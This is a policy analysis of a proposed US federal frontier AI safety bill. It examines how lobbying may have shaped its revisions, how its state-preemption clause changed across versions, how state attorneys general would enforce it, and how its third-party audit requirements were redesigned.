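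The sponsors' statements are direct evidence, but the sponsors have reasons to look responsive. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that Trahan signalled on 9 June that the framework was open to changes. Scott Peters said at the July introduction that "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" had made a better bill. He did not name any group or clause, and he did not mention the companies, which had certainly commented too. Fathom (2026) thanked the sponsors for adopting substantive improvements from across the field, but Fathom had reasons to praise the process because it had developed and promoted the verification model in the bill.

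A statement is more useful as evidence of influence if it names a particular fault before the sponsors fix it. Bullock complained that the draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, and that a developer might hire an auditor and then ignore the findings. He reported that Trahan's office had signalled it might be willing to fix both problems. If later versions do fix them, that will be stronger evidence of influence than matching text alone, although other critics may have raised the same faults in private.

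Claims that outside comment changed a bill are weakest when something else could explain the change. The July bill kept only the frontier rules from the June draft. Critics had called the draft convoluted, but Saxena gives a simpler reason for the cut, which would have applied even if nobody had commented. As one bill, the package might have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills along committee lines.

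The sponsors most likely narrowed the preemption clause because of outside criticism and the Democratic commission's refusal to negotiate from the draft. Committee boundaries don't explain the change. Almost every opponent had attacked the clause, and narrowing it meant giving up part of what Obernolte had sought from the start. The evidence doesn't show whether ARI, the state lawmakers or Bullock in particular brought about the change, because they all pushed in the same direction during the same weeks.

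The critics' demands had been public since June, so they alone don't explain the November outline. Democrats had just won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan could now expect her party to control the committees in January, so she had less reason to keep concessions she had made to a Republican partner.

### What research has found about lobbying

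Political scientists have struggled with the same problem. Lobbyists choose issues they have a chance of winning and talk mostly to members who already agree with them, so success after lobbying doesn't prove that the lobbying worked.

The best-known attempt to avoid this problem is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech. They asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists, weighted towards the more active ones, which issue they had most recently worked on. This gave them 98 issues, including many that had never made the news. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials on the various sides and followed each issue from 1999 to 2002. Policy did not change on about 60 percent of the issues.

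The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, while the side with more high-level government allies won more than three-quarters of the time. The political scientists did not conclude that money was useless, because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, which evened out the two sides' spending. Wealthy interests had also shaped existing policy over many years, so they could often win by preventing change.

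This partly fits the dispute over the June draft. Unions and small charities sided with a group that could afford a six-figure advertising campaign, and the technology companies did not all want the same bill. The finding about allies also suggests why the Democratic commission's statement may have mattered despite being short. But the study measured which side won an issue, so it would count a company that lost the fight over audits as defeated even if the company obtained a definition that exempted most of its models.

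*Buying Amendments?* (Amy McKay, 2020) compares the wording of lobbyists' letters to the Senate Finance Committee about the 2009 health reform with the amendments that committee members offered. Senators were more likely to offer an amendment matching a group's request if the group's lobbyists had given them campaign money. The donations may not have caused the amendments, since lobbyists give to senators who already share their aims. McKay's method also requires the letters themselves, and nobody has those sent to the June draft's mailbox.

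Agency rulemaking offers better data because the comments are public. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to move their final rules towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what others wanted. Business comments may have been easier to use because they included costs and alternative wording. The result may not fully apply to bills, because members of Congress answer to voters in a way that agency staff don't.

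These studies make it plausible that detailed requests from well-connected groups change clauses in bills. They give less support to the idea that the biggest spender gets the law it wants. They also suggest that the most likely outcome for a contested bill is that it doesn't become law.

### A draft that lost its supporters

The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 went through much the same process as the Obernolte-Trahan text, with more powerful sponsors. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a discussion draft on 7 April 2024 that would have given Americans national rights over their personal data. Like the AI bill, it was a trade in which Republicans would get preemption of many state privacy laws and Democrats would get strong federal rules, including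 a right for individuals to sue companies.

The draft would also have barred companies from using personal data in ways that discriminated by race, sex, religion or disability, and required the largest companies to assess their algorithms for harm. Civil rights groups had argued for such provisions for years, and including them gave Democrats a reason to accept preemption.

Business groups objected to the right to sue and thought the bill would leave too many state laws in place. California's privacy agency warned that it would weaken protections Californians already had. A House subcommittee held a hearing on 17 April, and on 23 May it approved a revised draft by voice vote and sent it to the full committee.

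On 20 June, a week before the full committee's markup, the committee released another version without the civil rights and algorithm provisions. McMorris Rodgers introduced it as H.R. 8818 five days later. The deletion seems to have been an attempt to win over Republicans, especially the House leaders who controlled the floor. But it turned civil rights groups, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, against the bill, and dozens of organizations asked the committee to postpone the markup.

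The concession did not win over the Republican leaders either. The bill still contained the right to sue and a preemption clause that business groups found too weak. On 27 June, the committee cancelled the markup shortly before it was due to start. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed interference by Republican leaders. The bill never got another markup and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

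The deletion alone probably did not kill the bill. Republican leaders could have kept it off the floor even if every civil rights group had kept supporting it. In 2022 the same committee approved an earlier privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor because Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, objected to its effect on her state's law. The committee's mistake in 2024 was to give up a provision that existing supporters needed before it had a firm promise from the people it hoped to gain.

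Obernolte and Trahan avoided this in July, when all four members who had backed the June draft co-sponsored the narrower bill. By November they were closer to it, because Trahan was making changes that many of the June critics wanted but Obernolte had not accepted.

### Whose comments count

Campaign donations can help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a field experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of the organization's members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organization told a randomly chosen group of offices that the attendees were donors and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials took part in the meetings three to four times as often when they knew about the donations.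 The experiment measured access and did not show that any policy changed.

Lobbyists' personal connections are also worth money. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24 percent of their lobbying revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had apparently been paying for the connection.

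Expertise can partly make up for a lack of money. Bullock, a lawyer at a research group, identified two faults that the sponsors could fix in a few lines, and Trahan's office engaged with him on both. The 203 state lawmakers had far more political weight, but they asked for the removal of the provision that had brought Obernolte into negotiations. Axios reported that Trahan publicly defended the provision, telling critics that her plan reshaped state power without stripping it away. Bullock's request was smaller and easier to grant, so sponsors may be able to show a long list of changes made in response to comments without addressing the main dispute.

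People without a specialist are more likely to be heard through a joint letter, which usually reduces their views to one demand. A small AI company may not know that the draft exists, even if a badly written threshold could drive away its best customer. Staff may set aside a parent's email to the mailbox about a chatbot because the frontier rules don't cover the harm it describes.

Private comments make all of this harder to judge. BSA's public statement lists thresholds among its concerns but doesn't say whether it wanted them higher or lower. A company can praise a bill in public and ask for an exemption in private. If the sponsors leave a duty out from the start, comparing published versions won't reveal the omission. Secrecy also weakens the advice. If a developer tells staff that giving auditors access would expose its model weights, a security researcher who knows a safe way to provide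 that access can't respond, because she hasn't seen the claim.

Sponsors could reduce the problem with little effort by asking commenters for permission to publish their comments and by releasing, with each new version of the bill, a list of the main changes and the reasons for them. Some companies would then withhold details about security weaknesses that staff ought to know, so sponsors would need to keep a confidential channel for those details. They could still publish who had used the channel and which sections of the bill the comments concerned.

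## Revising the preemption clause

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the preemption clause between June and July, and Trahan proposed another version on her own in November. The June draft would have displaced a wide range of state laws for three years. The July bill would displace a narrower range with no end date, and the November outline would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

### June: any law on developing a model

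Section 121 of the June draft would have barred states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, in wording quoted by Tech Policy Press. The ban would have applied regardless of how large the developer was or how dangerous its model was. States could still have regulated how businesses offer and use AI. They would also have kept their general laws on matters such as civil rights, and injured people could still have brought product liability claims.

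Many state laws cover both development and use. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives chatbots as an example. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived preemption. If the law also required changes to how a company trains or tests the model, the company could have argued that the law regulated development. A ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm could raise this problem, because retraining the model may be the only reliable way to comply.

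Rep. Lori Trahan's office used two verbs to describe the draft's effect on existing state laws. The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), because it would put similar duties into federal law. It would "preempt" California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated content, without replacing either with a binding federal rule. In both cases, the states could no longer have enforced their own statutes. The word "federalize" may have misled some readers. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the three frontier laws, while DLA Piper concluded that it could preempt all three.

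### July: three subjects and no end date

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the July bill, bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, including their safety policies and test results;
- audits, certification and other outside checks related to catastrophic risk;
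- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

State laws on other subjects would stand. California could keep AB 2013, for example, because it requires developers to publish summaries of their training data whether or not a model is dangerous. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it also covers small developers. The June draft would have freed them from it, but the July revision would not.

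The clause preempts state laws on only a few subjects, but it protects many companies from them. The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while section 9 shields anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Suppose a company trains a model with half that much computation, and the model turns out to be good at designing pathogens. The company would have no federal duties under the bill, and its home state could not pass a law requiring it to publish a safety plan. Only Congress could close this gap, because the Commerce Department would have no power to lower the threshold.

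The part on incident reports is also broader than its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting". It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not require any link to catastrophic harm. It might therefore cover a state law that made companies tell a regulator when a chatbot had harmed an adult. A court could read the wording more narrowly, because the examples that follow it are all serious, such as stolen model weights. The savings clause exempts state rules to protect children.

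Another surprising weakness of the clause is that it does not mention outright bans on releasing a model. It stops states from demanding disclosures, audits and reports, and from making developers get outside approval before a release. But a state could arguably forbid the release of a model that failed a safety test, even though it could not require the developer to publish the result. Developers would reply that such a ban obstructs the federal system of emergency orders and so is barred by conflict preemption. They might well win, but they would have to go to court first.

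The July bill's savings clause no longer mentions common-law claims, which the June draft expressly kept. Most of these claims would probably survive as "generally applicable laws". But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" also blocked injury claims under the common law. The July bill also uses the word "requirements", so a developer sued after a disaster would have good reason to cite that case.

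Section 9 has no sunset, and the summary of the July bill from Lori Trahan's office mentions none for any other section. Some later press reports confuse the July bill with the June draft, which had a three-year limit. In September, Saxena described that limit as if it were still part of the proposal. Keith, reporting on the panel of 1 December, attributed a three-year limit to a "Frontier AI Act". At the panel, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That is a fair complaint about the June draft, but the July bill would restrict the states for as long as the law lasted.

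Section 9 also has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frontier AI frameworks and hire their first compliance auditors. If the President signed the bill on 1 January 2027, states might lose the power to enforce similar duties that day, but the federal duties would not bind developers until 1 January 2028. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, called the July bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

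### What "new" does to existing laws

Whether that gap would open depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. It has at least three possible meanings.

The most natural reading of "new" is "later than this Act". A landlord who promises no new charges has not promised to drop the old ones. On this reading, California, New York and Illinois would keep their existing frontier laws but could not add to them, and the other 47 states could not pass their own. Developers would have to comply with three state laws and a federal one indefinitely, instead of the single national standard that Obernolte wanted.

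"New" could also mean "not already required by this Act". States could then keep duties that duplicate the federal ones and would lose only those that go beyond them. For example, California could still require a published framework, but Illinois might have to give up any reporting deadline shorter than the federal one.

The sponsors seem to have intended a third meaning. Lori Trahan's office described the clause as "aimed at" frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. For the clause to reach existing statutes, "new" would have to cover any duty a state adds to federal law, whatever its date. That would make the word redundant, and courts usually avoid such readings.

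Both sides would find support in the drafting history. The June draft barred states from "continuing in effect" their laws on model development, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. The July bill drops that phrase and bars states only from adopting or enforcing the new obligations. California's lawyers could argue that the sponsors removed the phrase to spare existing laws. A developer's lawyers would answer that "enforce" already covers existing laws and that the sponsors' summary names three of them. A judge might give little weight to either argument, because Congress never voted on the June draft or the summary. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to presume in a state's favour because the statute had an express preemption clause, and it relied on the clause's plain wording instead, but that approach would not help much here.

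The ambiguity may be a mistake, or it may have let each lead sponsor describe the clause differently to their own party. Either way, adding one sentence with a date would remove the ambiguity.

Some parts of the state laws would survive under any of these readings. Section 9 does not cover whistleblower protection, so California and Illinois could still require developers to tell employees their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. These state protections matter more because the July bill dropped the federal whistleblower section. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep their ownership filings up to date. Those requirements would probably survive too, because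 the filings aren't about catastrophic risk.

### November: a federal floor

Trahan's November outline calls for "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan promised the full text when she released the outline. She had not published it ten days later, so the exact wording of the clause is unknown.

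A federal floor would have little practical effect on weaker state laws. If a company must report an incident to the federal government within 15 days, a state deadline of 30 days adds little burden, though the company might be glad to avoid a second filing. The main change would be for stricter state laws, most of which the July bill would have blocked and the outline would allow.

According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had still not signed on by 1 December. In July, his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* had promoted the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". A floor would let that patchwork grow, which probably explains his reluctance. H.R. 9925 still contains the July clause.

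### Seven state measures under the three versions

The table below shows how each version would apply to five enacted laws and two bills. The entries for SB 813 use the text that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025. The November entries assume that the floor covers the same three subjects as the July clause.

| State measure | What it requires | June draft | July bill | November outline |
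|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Mostly falls for three years | Depends on "new"; whistleblower rules survive | Stricter parts survive |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours; ownership filings | Mostly falls for three years | Depends on "new"; ownership filings probably survive | Stricter parts survive |
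| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to New York, plus third-party audits and whistleblower protection | Mostly falls for three years | Depends on "new"; whistleblower rules survive | Stricter parts survive |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Falls for three years | Survives | Probably survives |
| California SB 942 | Watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video | Falls in part for three years | Survives | Probably survives |
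| California SB 813 (bill) | Voluntary certification by private bodies, with some protection in lawsuits | Unclear | Probably survives | Unclear |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | Safety plan, incident reports within 15 days, child-protection plan, whistleblowers' right to sue | Safety plan falls; child-protection plan probably survives | Safety plan and incident reports fall; the rest survives | Stricter parts survive |

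Utah's bill, HB 286, is the easiest to classify under the July clause because the state has not passed it, so its duties would be new on almost any reading. The White House wrote to Utah's senate majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast, even though a committee of the Republican-controlled state house had approved it without dissent. A federal floor would protect the bill from preemption but would not stop the White House from lobbying against it again.

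It is harder to tell whether the July clause would preempt SB 813. Certification falls squarely within the clause's second subject, but the clause bars only obligations, and certification under SB 813 is voluntary. A federal floor might be more likely to preempt the bill. Certified developers would gain some protection in injury lawsuits, so a court might consider the scheme less protective than federal law, at least for the people who were hurt.

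### Who decides what is "more protective"

The Illinois law shows why the comparison is difficult. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while the June draft gives them 15 days. It also requires outside audits but, unlike the federal proposals, does not set up a licensing system for verifiers. If Trahan's final text kept the 15-day deadline, the Illinois law would be stricter on reporting and looser on who may check a developer's work. A judge who compared the two laws as a whole might uphold or strike down the entire Illinois law. One who compared them duty by duty would probably uphold the 72-hour deadline and strike down parts of the audit rules.

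Some state and federal requirements can't be compared by counting hours. Suppose a state required developers to publish their test results in more detail than federal law did. Outside researchers could then find more mistakes, but attackers might learn a model's weaknesses. The developer would therefore call the law dangerous, even though the state considered it more protective.

Congress has answered the question in different ways in other laws. Health-privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law, leave "more stringent" state laws in force and define the term in some detail. For example, a state law qualifies if it gives patients greater access to their own records, a test courts can apply without much guesswork. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, on financial privacy, gives the decision to a federal agency, now the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Under the Clean Air Act,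 California may set its own vehicle emission standards if it finds them at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate" and obtains a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency.

The Clean Air Act is the least encouraging model, although Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited it in June as an example of federal and state governments working together. The first Trump administration withdrew part of a California waiver in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and Congress voted to cancel other waivers in 2025. Carmakers had to plan for rules that might change after each election.

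If the Commerce Department made the decision for AI, its officials would be serving the administration that called HB 286 "unfixable". They could decide quickly, but state lawmakers would have little reason to trust them. Courts would be more independent but much slower, and a judge could suspend a state law during the case. The best choice is probably a detailed definition that judges apply duty by duty, with a short list of state rules that Congress has already judged to be stricter. The list would settle the easy cases without a lawsuit.

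### The powers offered to state attorneys general

In return for losing some of their own laws, states would get to help enforce the federal one. The June draft let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident and audit reports and sue developers that broke the rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan presented this as a single standard with several enforcers, so that the public would not depend on the federal government alone. That matters most to Democrats while a Republican administration runs the Justice Department. Democrats also won five more attorney general offices in November.

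The July bill keeps the offer. Under its section on independent verification, a state attorney general who has opted in can seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation and ask a court to order the developer to comply. The state must normally notify the US Attorney General and send a copy of the complaint before it files, and the US Attorney General may join the case. While a federal lawsuit over a violation is pending, no state can start its own against the same developer. If a state sues first, a later federal lawsuit pauses the state's case.

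The state can resume its case only if the federal one ends without a binding decision on the merits. A federal attorney general who wanted to help a developer could therefore sue after a state did, agree to a small penalty in a binding judgment and probably end the state's claim. The bill does not require a settlement to be adequate or the state to consent to it. Adding either requirement would make the offer to the states much more valuable.

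Other details limit the power. State attorneys general opt in under regulations that the Commerce Department "may" write, with no deadline, so an unwilling official could delay the whole arrangement. The bill is also inconsistent about what the attorneys general would receive. One provision lets them opt in to receive the verifiers' reports and doesn't mention redactions, another sends them a redacted copy, and a third gives only federal officials access to the full version on request. A state lawyer can ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction, but would have to do so without seeing the redacted text.

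The penalty provision seems to contain a lettering error. It lists violations of subsection (k), which is the opt-in and imposes no duty on developers, but omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep assessment reports for five years. Neither federal nor state lawyers could therefore fine a very large developer for discarding those reports, though they could ask a court to order it to keep them. States would also have no role in enforcing emergency orders, because only the US Attorney General could go to court to enforce them.

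Whether federal or state penalties are tougher depends on the violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the June draft's penalties, also up to $1 million a day, might be weaker than those of New York and Illinois, which allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation and don't clearly limit the total per day. But for a developer that went without a safety framework for 100 days, the federal limit would be $100 million. The federal penalties look strong enough. States would lose more by being unable to add duties that Congress had missed, even though they could enforce the ones it had chosen.

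### One national rule or many

The best-known figure in the argument for preemption comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. More than nine-tenths of the saving therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. CCIA supplied its own assumptions for both, and no independent source supports the estimate.

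Even if the assumptions are right, the figure has little bearing on the July bill. Wagener published it seven months before the June draft, so it can't measure the effect of any of the three clauses. State rules that might slow adoption at a hospital or a bank mostly govern how organizations use AI, and the July bill would not preempt those. Removing a few large developers' duty to publish safety plans would not lead many hospitals to buy AI sooner. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it would not count the harm that state laws prevent.

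CCIA's analysis also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025. Companies need to comply only with the 131 that became law, about one in nine. Still, 131 new laws in a year is a lot for a small firm's lawyers to read, which supports a milder claim about cost.

Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave a more concrete example on the December panel, which Keith covered. Some states require websites to verify users' ages, while laws also restrict collecting the personal information needed to do so. This is a real problem for companies subject to both, but the July bill expressly leaves laws about protecting children online to the states. The example therefore supports a much broader clause than the one Obernolte and Trahan introduced.

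Frontier safety laws differ less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills with international approaches and found four recurring measures: a safety framework, public disclosure of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The laws of California, New York and Illinois also use the same 10^26 threshold. Where the laws differ only in degree, a developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, although California allows only 24 hours in emergencies.

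Complying with state laws is harder when their requirements differ. One state might count a brief error during testing as a loss of control, while another might require an audit method that a third rejects. Companies with billions in revenue can manage three similar laws, but 20 different ones could take up safety researchers' time with paperwork. The case for uniform AI rules therefore rests mostly on the laws states may pass later.

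A second argument for a national rule seems stronger than the one about cost. A developer usually trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so a California rule on training affects people in Ohio who never voted for it. An unsafe model can also harm people far from the state that failed to regulate it. Fiefia accepted much of this on the panel. He wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The July clause divides authority in almost the same way, though it would block the safety-plan part of his own bill.

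On the other side, states have done much of the work the federal text depends on. The June draft took wording from California's law, and Illinois required outside audits before Congress had voted on an audit requirement. This year Virginia ordered a study of independent verification organizations. "These are laboratories of democracy," Fiefia told the panel. The comparison is less apt for catastrophic risk, because disasters are too rare for anyone to judge a law by counting them. But states can still find out whether auditors discover real faults and whether companies report incidents on time. A permanent federal ceiling would end most of those experiments before anyone had results from the federal system.

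States can also act faster. Within about a year, three state legislatures passed frontier AI laws, while Congress passed none. A hurried state law can contain the same sort of drafting errors as the federal bills, but one state's mistake is easier to undo than a mistake in a federal statute that bars every state from trying something else.

On balance the evidence favours a floor, at least until the federal duties have applied for a few years. The cost of complying with three similar state laws is modest for the companies they cover, and no one yet knows whether federal verification works. If many states passed incompatible rules, the case for a ceiling would be much stronger. A sunset on the July clause would have been a reasonable compromise, because Congress would have had to look at the results.

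### What explains the changes

The July narrowing fits the criticism made in June. In the sponsors' summary, Lori Trahan's office explained that section 9 "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", which restates the one-to-one principle Bullock had asked for. This makes his influence more likely than the list of subjects alone would, though her staff could have reached the idea without him.

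Outside criticism does not explain why the sponsors removed the sunset. The 203 state lawmakers who wrote in June wanted no preemption at all, so a permanent clause was worse for them in that respect. Obernolte may have asked for permanence in exchange for the narrower list. The sponsors may also have removed every expiry date at once, since the main federal duties in the June draft would have ended after three years too. The July summary does not mention the change, and some people who welcomed the narrower clause may not have noticed it.

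In November the wording again matched what critics had asked for, but the shared vocabulary is weak evidence that they influenced it, because "floor" and "ceiling" are standard terms in American debates about preemption. The Tech Oversight Project had complained in June that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. More than 130 organizations had asked for a federal floor the same month.

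The Tech Oversight Project also published polls from both sponsors' districts, in which 63 percent of Trahan's constituents and 56 percent of Obernolte's opposed efforts to "weaken" their states' AI laws on catastrophic risk. The group had commissioned the polls to fight the bill, and the wording encouraged opposition, since few people favour weakening a law against catastrophes. The polls may have worried Trahan, but the bill she introduced in July, after they were conducted, still limited how far states could regulate AI.

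Trahan released her outline 16 days after the election, and the election explains that timing better than the polls do. It explains less about the revision she chose. She could have restored the sunset or lengthened the savings clause, and either would probably have been easier for Obernolte to accept. She chose a floor instead, the change that unions, advocacy groups and state lawmakers could most readily support, so their campaign probably shaped the content. If her staff turned out to have drafted the floor before 3 November, that would suggest the critics influenced the revision more than the election did.

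## Revising the audit provisions

The July bill would bar states from adding audit duties for catastrophic risk, so the public would depend largely on the federal audits to catch a careless developer. Obernolte and Trahan redesigned those audits between June and July. In the June draft, a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would have examined every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million twice a year. The July bill would split that work into an annual compliance audit for large developers and a continuing IVO assessment for only very large developers.

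### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer keeps its own promises. Suppose a frontier AI framework says that staff will ask each new model 50 questions about dangerous pathogens, and that a senior manager must approve the release if the model answers more than five. The auditor looks for the test records and, if required, the manager's approval. If these are there, the developer passes, even though a biologist might consider 50 questions far too few.

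An adequacy assessment addresses the biologist's complaint. The assessor asks who wrote the questions, whether the testers tried to trick the model into answering requests it would normally refuse, and why the limit is five. Assessors therefore need to understand pathogens as well as documentation, and two competent assessors may disagree.

The June draft required IVOs to check whether a developer's plan was good enough and whether the developer followed it, because a developer can follow a weak plan or ignore a good one. Under the July bill, only very large developers need a licensed assessor to judge whether their plans are good enough. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses a third party to assess its safeguards, but the bill sets no schedule for that work and does not require the third party to be licensed.

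The July version also narrows the compliance audit. Under the June draft, the IVO would have checked whether a developer obeyed the bill's transparency and audit rules, including the deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the July version, the auditor checks only whether the developer complies with its own framework. A developer that reported a stolen model three weeks late would break the law, but its auditor would have no duty to look for the delay unless the framework mentioned the deadline.

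To discourage weak frameworks, the July bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for them within 180 days. According to the summary from Lori Trahan's office, frameworks must conform to these requirements. But the fines apply to violations of the section that obliges developers to write frameworks, and that section lists nine topics without mentioning the Under Secretary's requirements. A developer could argue that it owes no fine for a framework that covers all nine topics badly. Congress could settle this by adding a phrase to the section that requires frameworks to meet the minimum requirements.

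### Three companies under both tests

The June draft counted revenue in the previous calendar year. The July House text adds up revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months and repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. Because the thresholds apply to three-year totals, the yearly averages needed to meet them are only a third of the stated figures. A developer counts as very large if it averages just over $1.67 billion a year in revenue and $3.33 billion in spending on developing, training, securing and testing AI.

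The three invented companies below have each trained a frontier model. Each started from nothing and has earned and spent the same amount every year since.

| Company | Revenue a year | AI spending a year | June draft | July bill after one year | July bill after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600 million | $400 million | Large | Not large | Large |
| B | $60 million | $1.5 billion | Not large | Large | Large |
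| C | $6 billion | $12 billion | Large | Very large | Very large |

Company A would have needed an IVO twice a year under the June draft. Under the July bill, it would need no outside audit for 30 months, until its spending reached $1 billion, and then only the annual compliance audit. Company B would go from no audit to an annual one. Company C would still need an IVO, along with a separate compliance audit.

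The measuring period matters most for A. If its $600 million and $400 million were three-year totals, it would fall below the July spending test and probably below the June revenue test too. On that reading, B would still be large under the July bill, and C would still be very large.

The July bill is weaker than the June draft for companies that fall just short of the very large tier. Suppose a fourth company, D, earns $2 billion and spends $3 billion a year. Its three-year totals are $6 billion and $9 billion, so it misses the tier by $1 billion of spending. The June draft would have required an outside judgment of D's safeguards every six months. The July bill requires only the annual compliance audit, although D's model may be as dangerous as C's.

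The spending test would cover Company B, which might well call itself a start-up, despite Scott Franklin's claim that the test spares start-ups. But a revenue test would miss laboratories like B, because investors can pay for a very capable model long before customers do. The July bill also drops the $50 million revenue floor for its lowest tier, so a nonprofit that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on the model and report safety incidents.

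The change may affect few of today's leading developers. Tech Policy Press listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that the June threshold would capture. All five probably count as very large under the July bill, and Google and Meta exceed its revenue test many times over. The companies most likely to lose an adequacy assessment are the next largest developers.

Both versions define an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and don't mention direct control. Under a literal reading, a parent company that owns all of its AI subsidiary directly is not an affiliate, so its revenue would not count. A court would probably reject a reading that made evasion so easy, but the sponsors could remove the risk by changing the phrase to "directly or through an intermediary".

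### Whether the July audits are stricter

| Subject | June draft: IVO audit | July bill: compliance audit | July bill: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| What it checks | Compliance and adequacy | Compliance with the framework | Adequacy |
| How often | Every six months | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
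| When it starts | One year after enactment | One year after enactment | One year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence |
| Limits on access | Security rules and "access limitations" | Security rules, including bans on copying | Security rules only |
| Public report | No | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Licensed auditor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Auditor's immunity from lawsuits | Yes, with one exception | No | Yes, with one exception |
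| Regulator | CAISI | Under Secretary | Under Secretary |
| Developer's maximum fine | $1 million a day | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |
| Expiry | After three years | None | None |

For a company like C, adequacy reports would arrive at least as often as under the June draft, and only the compliance check would drop from twice a year to once. The IVO could report more often than every six months if it thought the risks required it. The June draft was unclear about how often audits should happen. One clause required them "semi-annually", while another let CAISI demand them "more frequently than once every 12 months", wording that looks left over from an annual schedule.

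The later start is a bigger concession. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have to write licensing rules by 30 June, but would have no deadline for issuing a licence. If the first IVO got its licence on 1 January 2028, very large developers could wait until 1 January 2029 to hire one. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, the duty to hire one would never start. The June draft had the opposite fault, because its duty began after a year even if no auditor was licensed.

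The clearest gain in the July bill is that developers would have to post a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report on their websites within 30 days. Under the June version, the reports would have gone to CAISI, which could have published only periodic summaries of findings across developers. The change would let outside researchers see whether an auditor had found problems and let customers compare companies.

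The redaction rules could undo much of this. The July bill adds a reason for redaction that wasn't in the June draft, letting developers black out material to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". Those mechanisms are largely what an audit report covers. In IVO reports, the developer may redact only what is reasonably necessary, and officials can ask the Under Secretary to review an excessive redaction, but the bill provides no such review for compliance audits.

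The rules on government access to compliance audits are inconsistent. One provision gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General a redacted report on request. Another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version. The Attorney General, who would bring a lawsuit, has no right to the full compliance report but can get the full IVO report.

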